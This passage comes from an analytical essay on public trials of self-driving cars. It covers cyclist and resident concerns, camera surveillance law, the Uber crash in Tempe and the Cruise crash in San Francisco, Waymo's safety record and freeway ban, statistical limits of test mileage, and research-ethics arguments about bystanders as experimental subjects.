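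The most useful answers concerned Railroad Street, where two sets of tracks cross the road at a sharp angle and a cyclist who rides straight on can catch a wheel and fall. Regular riders swing out to cross the tracks at a right angle. Several said that test cars from Argo AI, another developer, passed or approached them without leaving room for this, whereas most human drivers saw the turned wheel and held back. RMU Sentry Media's *Bike Pittsburgh seeks input on cycling next to Uber's self-driving cars* reports that, before the second survey, a rider had broken an arm after a test car came too close and forced him towards the tracks. A general question about comfort would probably not have revealed this problem, and an engineer who did not cycle there might not have thought of it.

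A direct comparison between Pittsburgh and San Francisco would be unfair. The Pittsburgh test cars had a person at the wheel, so a cyclist could still look for the driver's face, while many of the San Franciscans were writing about cars with nobody inside. The gap between the two sets of answers may come partly from that and partly from who was asking, since a cycling group's survey and a regulator's file on whether to expand a service attract different people.

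### Cones, vandalism and what they can tell a company

In the summer of 2023, San Franciscans found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car would make it stop, and activists posted videos of themselves doing it. Others stepped in front of the cars to test them or get in their way. Nordhoff calls all of this resistance, a term that would also cover a letter to the commission. Resistance can be passive, such as making excuses not to use a technology, or active, such as speaking against it and forming coalitions. Sabotage is at the aggressive end.

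Nordhoff argues that companies and researchers wrongly treat resistance as an obstacle to overcome. Researchers have mostly studied what makes people accept autonomous vehicles, often by asking young men who like technology. People resist when they perceive a threat, and the threat may be real. A company that asks what the threat is can learn about a flaw that satisfied passengers would never mention. For example, only people stuck behind the car could describe the problem with the 44 bus.

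The argument is persuasive about letters but harder to extend to people who stop cars with cones, because Nordhoff analysed only written comments and did not interview any of them. Some may have been protesting against the fleets, and others may have done it because it was funny. Riders in Pittsburgh, most of whom approved of the trials, told Bike Pittsburgh that they often "test" the cars to see how they respond. Watching what people do to a vehicle does not reveal their motive, so researchers would have to ask them.

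Nordhoff also wants design to continue until the vehicles cause no problem to any group. No road vehicle has ever met that standard, and better design will not satisfy a taxi driver who fears losing their job. It is reasonable, though, to require a company to find out what each objection is about and fix what it can.

A car that stops because of a cone blocks the bus behind it just as one with a software fault does. Attacks on cars with people inside are worse. In July 2026 Barmann described a vandalism incident in San Francisco that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in grave danger. With no driver to pull away, a passenger depends on software that is built to stop for people in the road, and attackers exploit this. A company can learn something from such an attack, especially about its emergency procedures, but that does not entitle the attacker to a hearing.

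Some resistance might fade if people had somewhere else to complain. After its first survey, Bike Pittsburgh found that cyclists had nowhere to report close calls, because a near miss does not warrant a police report and the cars carried no contact number, so it set up its own online form. In San Francisco, 16 of the sentences that Nordhoff counted were about liability, and several writers complained that the police could not ticket a driverless car. Nobody has tested whether a working complaints line reduces the use of cones against the cars, but it would at least separate people who want a fault fixed from those who want the cars gone.

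### Being filmed

An autonomous vehicle has to observe everyone around it to drive. Cameras cover every direction, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) locate objects, and some vehicles carry microphones to pick up sirens. The cameras can capture faces, number plates, front doors, and who is walking with whom. Developers save some of this data to investigate incidents and train the software. Unlike a private dashcam, which records one driver's trips, a fleet can pass the same house many times a day, and one company holds the recordings from every vehicle.

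Forty-two of the sentences that Nordhoff counted were about surveillance. A San Franciscan wrote that there was no way to escape the cameras "if one does not wish to consent". Others worried about the police, and one about states that might prosecute people for seeking an abortion. Nordhoff cites a 2017 study by Bloom and colleagues in which people were least uncomfortable with cars that only captured images and most uncomfortable with cars that tracked vehicles. So people may object less to the pictures themselves than to the possibility of joining them into a record of someone's movements.

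In the European Union and Britain, video of an identifiable person is personal data, even if the person was on a public street. The company running the trial does not need that person's consent. It can usually rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, provided the filming is necessary and the interests of the people filmed do not override its own. It has to tell people who is filming and why, and delete the footage when it no longer needs it. If it monitors public places systematically and on a large scale, it must assess the risks to people's privacy before it starts.

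In July 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen is based, fined the company €1.1 million over a test car that Austrian police had stopped near Salzburg in 2019. Cameras on the outside of the car were recording traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system, but the car lacked the signs with a camera symbol that should have informed other road users. The authority also found that Volkswagen had no data-processing contract with the firm that carried out the drives, had not assessed the privacy risks, and had left its security measures out of its records. It did not object to the test drives themselves.

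The fine was for poor paperwork and a lack of notice, so a company that puts up the signs can go on filming. A sign on a moving car does little for pedestrians, who can read it only when they are already in front of the camera, though it does tell them whom to contact afterwards.

Under the same law, anyone who appears in the footage may ask for a copy. The company may not know who the person is, however, and it does not have to collect more information about people just to answer such requests. Someone who gives an exact time and place has a better chance of getting it. The police can demand footage under their ordinary powers to obtain evidence, which in the United States usually means a warrant or subpoena. The United States has no general federal privacy law limiting what a company keeps, although California gives residents some rights over data that businesses hold about them.

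Nordhoff suggests that locals should be able to opt out of having their data analysed. But a company can leave a particular person out of its footage only if it can recognise them, so it would need a file of the faces of everyone who had opted out. Blurring every face and number plate soon after recording avoids this, but engineers who want a car to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road may need to see where the pedestrian is looking, which a blurred face doesn't show.

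## How much danger does a trial put on people outside the vehicle?

A trial with a handful of cars will probably never kill anyone, because the cars drive too few miles. But nobody can say how dangerous a new driving system is until it has driven a great many miles, and much of that evidence comes from public trials. Two American crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, show what can go wrong.

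### The death of Elaine Herzberg

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

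The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, just under the limit, with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber's fleet had driven the same 11-mile loop about 50,000 times. This part of Mill Avenue is a main road without pavements. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away and there were signs against crossing, although a decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a footpath. The city removed the path after the crash.

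The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. At the speed it was going, the car needed about two seconds of full braking to stop.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
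| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path; the system recognised an emergency and held off braking |
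| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. So although Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, the system kept treating her as something that had just appeared. Uber had also not designed the software to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, even though its safety drivers regularly encountered people doing this and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

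#### The brakes that Uber had switched off

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second after it recognised an emergency. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the safety driver take over, but the car gave the driver no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, although harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

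The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

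Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a track with an ordinary XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on, which it could presumably have done earlier.

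#### The safety driver and the company

Vasquez was looking down for a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance lasted from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to stop or at least reduce the impact.

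The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also pointed to decades of research on automation complacency, which shows that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the first lap that evening she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

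Uber had made this lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage and had never checked Vasquez's. Over ten months they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, and the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

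The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's poor oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Blood tests had found methamphetamine in her system, which may have affected her judgement. It is reasonable to put the safety driver first in explaining the final seconds. But Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own, so the safety of anyone in the road depended almost entirely on one person monitoring an automated system, a task people are known to do badly.

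Uber's prototype put other people in danger before anyone outside the company had examined how it worked. Arizona had no process for assessing applications to test, and still had none in November 2019. The NTSB recommended that every state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts assess the application before granting a permit. Ordinary trials in Britain still don't require an application.

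#### Who was held liable

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to a neighbouring county. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in her letter.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. According to NHPR, he said "it was not a question of if but when" a crash would happen. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had criticised Uber at length.

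Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. It also reran the Tempe crash in simulation with new software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers could fix this failure after the crash, but inspecting the design might have revealed it before she died.

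### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

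According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car moved again because its sensors had not detected that anyone was underneath. Pulling over is normally a precaution, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but in this case it caused the dragging. A human driver who had just run over somebody would probably have got out to look.

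#### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise contacted three regulators the next day, and none of them received an accurate verbal account:

- **The California DMV.** Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.
- **NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.** Cruise's staff tried to play the full video in a video call, but a technical problem stopped the part that showed the dragging. They didn't describe it, and they left it out of the written report they filed that afternoon. They gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but left the dragging out of a later report as well.
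- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).** A Cruise employee telephoned an analyst and said that the car had stopped immediately on impact, according to the CPUC. Cruise still had not mentioned the dragging to the commission when they spoke again on 18 October.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise responded online that it had "proactively" shared the full video with the California Public Utilities Commission, which found that claim inaccurate.

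Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. The state commission later fined the company $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (NBC Bay Area calls this the maximum). Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise paid $1.5 million and amended four earlier crash reports. In November 2024 it also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report to NHTSA. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms of that deal within three years.

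Cruise's three fines, which totaled just over $2.1 million, were all for what it told officials, and only the suspension also concerned how the car drove. The emphasis on reporting makes sense, because a regulator that relies on companies for information cannot tell when a fleet has become dangerous if a company leaves out the worst part of a crash. In this case the DMV took three weeks to act.

### Waymo's record

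Waymo has by far the best evidence that an autonomous fleet can be safe for the people around it. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company found that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

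Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a larger reduction for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. That result matters more to a neighbourhood than the overall figure, which includes people inside vehicles.

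Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on the human drivers it chose for comparison. But a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, had a similar result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. If so, residents would have reason to ask about the crash rate in their own city, since an average over several cities can hide a high rate in one of them.

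A pedestrian has good reason to think that a Waymo is less likely to hurt them than an ordinary car. Injuries are common enough to make the comparison strong. If Waymos had about 185 injury crashes over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had more than a thousand, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and only a very large flaw in the choice of comparison could reverse it.

#### The recall and the freeway ban

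Waymo's cars still had a dangerous weakness around road works. The company recalled nearly 4,000 of them in June 2026, after 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. It kept the cars off freeways until they received a software update to fix the problem (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, and it announced the decision six days later. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions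 had continued despite earlier corrections.

The ban covers testing as well as paid service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. Until then it had allowed its cars on freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the company's second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

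Waymo said that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't contradict its safety record. A crash count includes a hazard only after somebody has been hurt, so it leaves out a road worker who jumps clear of a car. The DMV was right to act on the hazard itself, because people inside a closure lower their guard on the assumption that traffic will stay out. The ban still allows Waymo to drive on residential streets, where speeds are lower but crews also dig up the road.

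### Why Waymo's record does not cover other developers

The 82% reduction applies to one company's software, sensors, maps and staff in the places where that company chose to drive. A council can't infer from it that autonomous vehicles in general are safer than human drivers, or that the prototype about to arrive in its area is. Uber's cars in 2018 also had lidar, radar and cameras, but the software used them poorly, automatic emergency braking was disabled and the safety driver was inadequately supervised. Another company's crash record could not have revealed these problems.

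Developers do not regard their systems as interchangeable. Waymo has called gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a fully self-driving one a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticise that approach. But whether or not it is right, its own record does not show how safe a car built that way would be, so each approach needs separate evidence.

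Waymo has the longest record partly because its cars did not have crashes like those that led regulators to stop Uber's and Cruise's tests. Judging the industry by Waymo alone leaves out those fleets. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test in California with a driver, and only six may test without one. So a test car that a resident sees is quite likely to use a system with a much shorter record than Waymo's.

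Waymo's success shows that the problem can be solved, at least in some cities, and other developers can copy methods that work. That is a reason to allow trials of new systems, because the eventual benefit could be large. But it is only weak evidence that a particular prototype is safe on its first day. It didn't fully establish that even Waymo's own cars would be safe on freeways, as the incidents there show.

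### How many miles would a developer need?

A company can be 95% confident that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do once they have driven about 3/*r* miles without a death, where *r* is the human rate of deaths per mile. If deaths happened at random at that same rate, the chance of the cars driving *n* miles without one would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

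NHTSA counted 40,901 deaths on American roads in 2023, or 1.26 for every 100 million miles driven. Pedestrians accounted for 7,314 of them, or about 0.225 per 100 million miles. The last column below uses the combined total of just over 9 million miles that all companies with testing permits drove in California in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026).

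| Deaths compared | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death | Time needed at 9 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the road | 1.26 | 238 million | About 26 years |
| Pedestrians only | 0.225 | 1.33 billion | Almost 150 years |

The last column makes the companies look better than it should, because it treats them all as one developer with one system. If each of the five cars in the Leeds trial drove 100 miles every day, the fleet would need about 1,300 years to make the first comparison and 7,300 to make the second. British roads are also safer than American ones, so the company would have to beat a lower death rate and drive even further.

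Road deaths in the United States have fallen somewhat since 2023, which also raises the number of miles required. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the first figure rises to about 270 million miles. Waymo's 271 million miles would be just enough for that comparison if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, but only about a fifth of what the pedestrian comparison requires. A single death, even one that another driver caused, raises the requirement from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*.

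The formula assumes that the cars, the software and the roads stay much the same. Test fleets change their software often, and a company that adds up miles from several versions is assuming that the latest is no worse than the earlier ones. Comparing quiet daytime streets with a national average that includes fast roads at night would also be misleading. A comparison with human drivers on the same streets at the same hours would be fairer, and could raise or lower the number of miles needed.

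#### Evidence that arrives sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a trial can gather evidence about them sooner. Waymo's analysis implies that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the same formula, a company whose cars drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash could show that its rate was below the human one. A large test fleet could drive that far, but the five cars in Leeds would need more than four years.

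Injuries and minor crashes are an imperfect guide to deaths, however. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two a pedestrian vandalised it. These incidents might have raised concerns about sudden braking, but none of them pointed to the failure in Tempe, where the car did not recognise a woman crossing the road.

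The distance driven was no better a guide to the danger. Fifty thousand trips round an 11.2-mile loop come to about 560,000 miles. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates more than about 400 times the human average, so Uber could have described the route as thoroughly tested while knowing almost nothing about how often its cars would kill someone.

A death early in a trial is much more informative. Human drivers kill, on average, about one pedestrian every 440 million miles. Even if Uber's whole programme had driven ten times as far as its cars had on the Tempe loop, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian over that distance. This comparison is rough, because Mill Avenue at night is more dangerous than an average mile, but it suggests that Uber's cars were worse than ordinary drivers.

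### What this means for people on the route

The risk that a new system poses to bystanders is unknown when public trials begin, but a small trial is unlikely to kill anyone even if the system is bad. If the Leeds cars were a hundred times as deadly to pedestrians as an average American driver, then at a combined 500 miles a day they would kill a pedestrian about once in 24 years. The danger grows with the size of the fleet, and Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe.

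Keeping a trial small also limits the evidence it produces, because the miles that could show a system to be safe are the same miles on which it might hurt someone. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average over the 3/*r* miles that the formula requires. When passengers ride in the cars, some of those miles replace journeys that people would have driven themselves at much the same risk. A test car that drives empty to collect data usually replaces nobody's journey, so all of its risk is extra.

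Simulation and track tests before the first car arrives can reduce the uncertainty, as can an attentive safety driver. Some particular dangers can be known even when the overall death rate is not. Uber could have tested on a track whether its car would stop for a person pushing a bicycle, as Thatcham did after the crash. Its engineers knew that they had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and its managers knew that drivers were using their phones. The public trial was needed to discover how often rare and unforeseen situations arise, but Herzberg died in a situation that Uber's training course had included.

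## Are people on the street subjects of an experiment?

A pedestrian who crosses in front of a company's test car is almost never a research subject under US federal rules. The European Union's rules on testing artificial intelligence leave the pedestrian's status unclear. The San Franciscans who called themselves guinea pigs were probably not research subjects in the legal sense, but the description may have been ethically fair for some trials.

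### Who counts as a human subject

In the United States, the main protection for people in experiments is the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that aims to produce generalisable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by intervening or interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Changing someone's surroundings for the research counts as intervening.

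Most such studies need approval from an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. The committee asks whether the researchers have kept the risks as low as they reasonably can, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, and how they will obtain informed consent. It can demand changes or stop a study.

The federal rules on human subjects apply to research that a federal agency carries out or supports. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, describes the office's remit in those terms. The Department of Transportation has adopted the same rules, so a university that tested a shuttle with a federal transport grant would have to work out whether it had any human subjects. A company that pays for its own road tests usually does not. However, trials of new drugs need ethical review whoever pays for them,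 and Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on human subjects in the state. Many universities also apply them to all their studies, so a doctoral student who wants to interview people at a crossing about a test car normally has to go through an ethics committee first, even if the company testing the car does not.

A federal grant would not necessarily help the pedestrian, though. *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar puzzle in hospitals. Researchers want to know whether a checklist for nurses improves patients' health. Only the nurses use the checklist, but the researchers measure the patients' health, so it is hard to say whether the patients are research subjects. The driving software in a road trial is like the checklist. Engineers who measure only how well the car brakes can say they are studying the car. If they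 measure how pedestrians react to it, they are collecting information about people whose surroundings they have changed, which fits the federal definition much better.

Filming a pedestrian does not necessarily make her a human subject, because what people do on a public street is not usually private information and engineers rarely need to know who she is. Health researchers have the same problem with wearable sensors, which also pick up people near the participant. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* calls these people "by-catch" and notes that they do not meet the definition of a human subject, so a committee may not consider their rights.

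American rules set no specific limit on the risk a study may pose to people outside it and do not require their consent, according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*. Seema Shah, a bioethicist quoted in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, says bystanders have only "scattered protections".

### Mollen's case for equal treatment

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (2024), Joost Mollen, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that ethics rules should not depend on who runs the test. He claims that companies and public bodies do much the same things to people as academic researchers when they test technology in public. He sees no relevant difference that justifies holding only some of them to external ethics rules, and argues that doing so encourages evasion.

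#### Do companies and universities do the same things to people?

Some researchers observe what would have happened anyway, while others create the events they study. Mollen thinks the second group bears more responsibility because its interventions can have unforeseen consequences. A street trial does both, since the car records people who would have been walking there anyway and also puts a new kind of driver among them. A university's prototype would do the same, and a pedestrian could not tell it from a company's car.

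Mollen accepts that many companies have their own ethics committees and codes, but a company can overrule its committee. Academic researchers must follow rules that others impose, and those rules can stop a study from going ahead.

This part of the argument is sound about what the vehicles do but weaker about what pedestrians would gain, because a review board might not count them as subjects even if a university ran the trial. Holding companies to the same rules as universities could bring passengers and survey respondents under ethical review but still exclude pedestrians. Including them would require changing the academic rules too.

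In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen similarly argues that research in everyday settings needs ethical oversight, but that this oversight cannot be based entirely on existing research ethics, partly because trials would have to change severely to respect norms such as informed consent.

#### Does anything justify the difference?

Mollen considers four possible justifications:

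- **Harm.** Perhaps the research that escapes ethics rules is less dangerous. Mollen's counterexample is the Uber car that killed a pedestrian. Both regulated and unregulated research include risky studies and harmless ones.
- **Setting.** Perhaps research in public places needs fewer protections. If so, that is a reason to relax the rules for everyone who works there, including universities.
- **Goal.** Companies want products and scholars want knowledge, but universities also develop products and companies also work on social problems.
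- **Professional role.** Scientists may have special duties because they spend public money or because society needs to trust science. Mollen replies that police forces run experiments with public money and no ethical review, and that companies test on infrastructure the public has paid for.

He calls his answer on professional roles "somewhat inconclusive", and it is the weakest of the four, since professions do take on duties that other people lack. But everyone has a duty not to endanger strangers, so this weakness matters less for street trials than it might for, say, publishing data.

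Mollen does not consider the objection that a vehicle regulator already protects people on the street. The objection is a good one where the regulator examines trials beforehand, as the Land Transport Authority does in Singapore and officials do for British pilots without a safety driver. It fails for ordinary British trials because no official examines them first, and it failed for Uber's trials in Arizona for the same reason. California is in between, because it requires a permit but relies heavily on what the company certifies.

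Even a strict vehicle regulator mostly asks whether the car is safe enough. An ethics committee would also ask whether the company could learn the same thing with less danger, who would bear the risk, who would benefit, and what the people affected could find out. A competent committee of academics would have asked what protected a pedestrian if the safety driver looked away, though it might well have missed the one-second delay in Uber's braking software.

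Vehicle regulators employ, or can hire, the engineers that review boards lack. So a sensible response to Mollen would be to make regulators ask these extra questions, which can protect pedestrians equally well without sending every road trial to a review board.

If two groups deserve the same treatment, a government could provide it by cutting universities' duties to match companies'. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann made this point about experiments on social media users, and Mollen agrees that the argument could support either lowering the standard for universities or raising it for companies. He prefers to raise it for companies, but doesn't make the case for that in his article. He also accepts that there is little evidence that ethics rules make participants safer.

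A haulage firm can send a lorry down a residential street without ethical review. If a test car is no more dangerous than the lorry, anyone who wants more protection against the car needs to explain why research should be treated differently.

#### Does the gap invite evasion?

Mollen's example is a study that Facebook carried out with researchers from Cornell University. Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge or consent, to find out whether their own posts would become more cheerful or gloomier. Cornell's review board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data before the Cornell researchers became involved. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of avoiding review on purpose, but he points out that others could do so the same way.

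Road trials often have a similar mixture of partners, as GATEway did. A university that wanted footage of cars nearly hitting pedestrians could obtain it from a company's fleet and describe it to its ethics committee as existing data. Mollen gives no example of this in road testing, so he has shown that it could happen but not that it is common. A company such as Waymo has never had to answer to a review board for its road tests, so it has no need to evade one.

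It is easier to find companies evading vehicle rules. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a Californian testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was monitoring each car. After the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit. Herzberg died there fifteen months later. It is unclear whether a Californian permit would have saved her, but the episode supports Mollen's worry that companies will go where the rules are least demanding. They could avoid one state's stricter ethics rules in the same way.

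### Using someone and putting someone at risk

Research in particular might call for protection because researchers use people. Alec Walen, a philosopher and legal scholar at Rutgers University, argues in *Using, risking, and consent* (2020) that researchers use their subjects as a means of carrying out a study, and so must normally obtain consent before exposing them to any substantial risk. Bystanders may face a similar risk, but because researchers do not use them, Walen concludes that their consent is more often unnecessary.

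Immanuel Kant held that we should treat people as ends in themselves and not as mere means. According to *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, many people see this principle as the source of the reluctance in research ethics to sacrifice individuals for the common good. An early proponent, Hans Jonas, thought any experiment on a person risked treating them as a "thing". On this view, secretly experimenting on someone is a problem even if there is no chance of hurting them.

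A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine the person absent. In some medical studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, and without the volunteers there would be no study. The researchers also put a volunteer's neighbour at risk, because the disease might spread to her, but they don't use her in the study. If she moved away, the study would go on as before and the researchers would be relieved.

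*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch's view that participants and bystanders seem to be moral equals, which makes it hard to justify protecting bystanders so much less. Neighbours are in some ways worse off than volunteers, because they may not know that the study exists, whereas volunteers have heard the risks explained, can leave, and may be paid.

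Walen's distinction answers only part of this objection, because it gives a reason why consent might matter more for the volunteer but no reason to let researchers expose the neighbour to greater danger. The two positions are reasonably compatible if researchers have to limit the risk to everyone and seek consent mainly from the people they use. Walen also concludes only that consent is unnecessary "more often" for bystanders, so some cases could still require a bystander's agreement.

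### A pedestrian in front of a test car

Suppose a woman crosses a residential street in Leeds in front of one of the five test cars. The car slows down and its cameras record her, and the company later uses the recording to train software that predicts what pedestrians will do. Whether the company is using her as a subject of its experiment or only putting her at risk depends on what it is trying to learn.

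| What happens | Does the car put her at risk? | Does the company use her? |
|---|---|---|
| She is an actor, hired to cross in front of the car on a closed track | Yes | Yes, with her agreement |
| She crosses while engineers are studying how the car copes with pedestrians | Yes | Yes. They need people to cross |
| She crosses while the car is on its way back to the depot | Yes | No |
| The company trains its software on the recording | The recording adds no physical risk | Yes, but only her recorded movements |

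Trials on residential streets often belong in the second row, since developers go there partly for the residents' unpredictable behaviour. If everyone stayed indoors throughout the trial, the developers would lose much of what they came for. By the test of absence, then, the pedestrian is more like the infected volunteer than the neighbour, which makes it harder to use Walen's distinction to show that street trials need no consent.

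Waymo's cars drove into road closures where people were working, but the company did not need the workers there and would have preferred an empty road. Similarly, Uber learned from Herzberg's death, but its test did not depend on her crossing the street.

Walen's rule concerns substantial risks, so being useful to a trial is not enough to make a pedestrian's consent necessary. For any one pedestrian, the risk from a small trial is tiny. If the Leeds cars killed one pedestrian every 24 years, each of 10,000 people who regularly walked the route would face a risk of about one in 240,000 a year. The average American's risk of dying as a pedestrian in 2023 was about one in 46,000. But 500 equally bad cars on the same streets would raise the risk to one in 2,400 a year, which most people would call substantial. A pedestrian could therefore have a weak claim to be asked at the start of a trial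 and a strong one later, although the engineers would be doing the same thing to her throughout.

Learner drivers are a difficulty for the argument that trials need consent because they use people on the street. Learners need real traffic to practise in, so they use the people around them in much the same sense, yet they aren't expected to ask for consent. One difference is that almost everyone who drives was once a learner, so the arrangement is mutual. Residents have no such arrangement with a car company, although they may eventually get safer streets from the trial.

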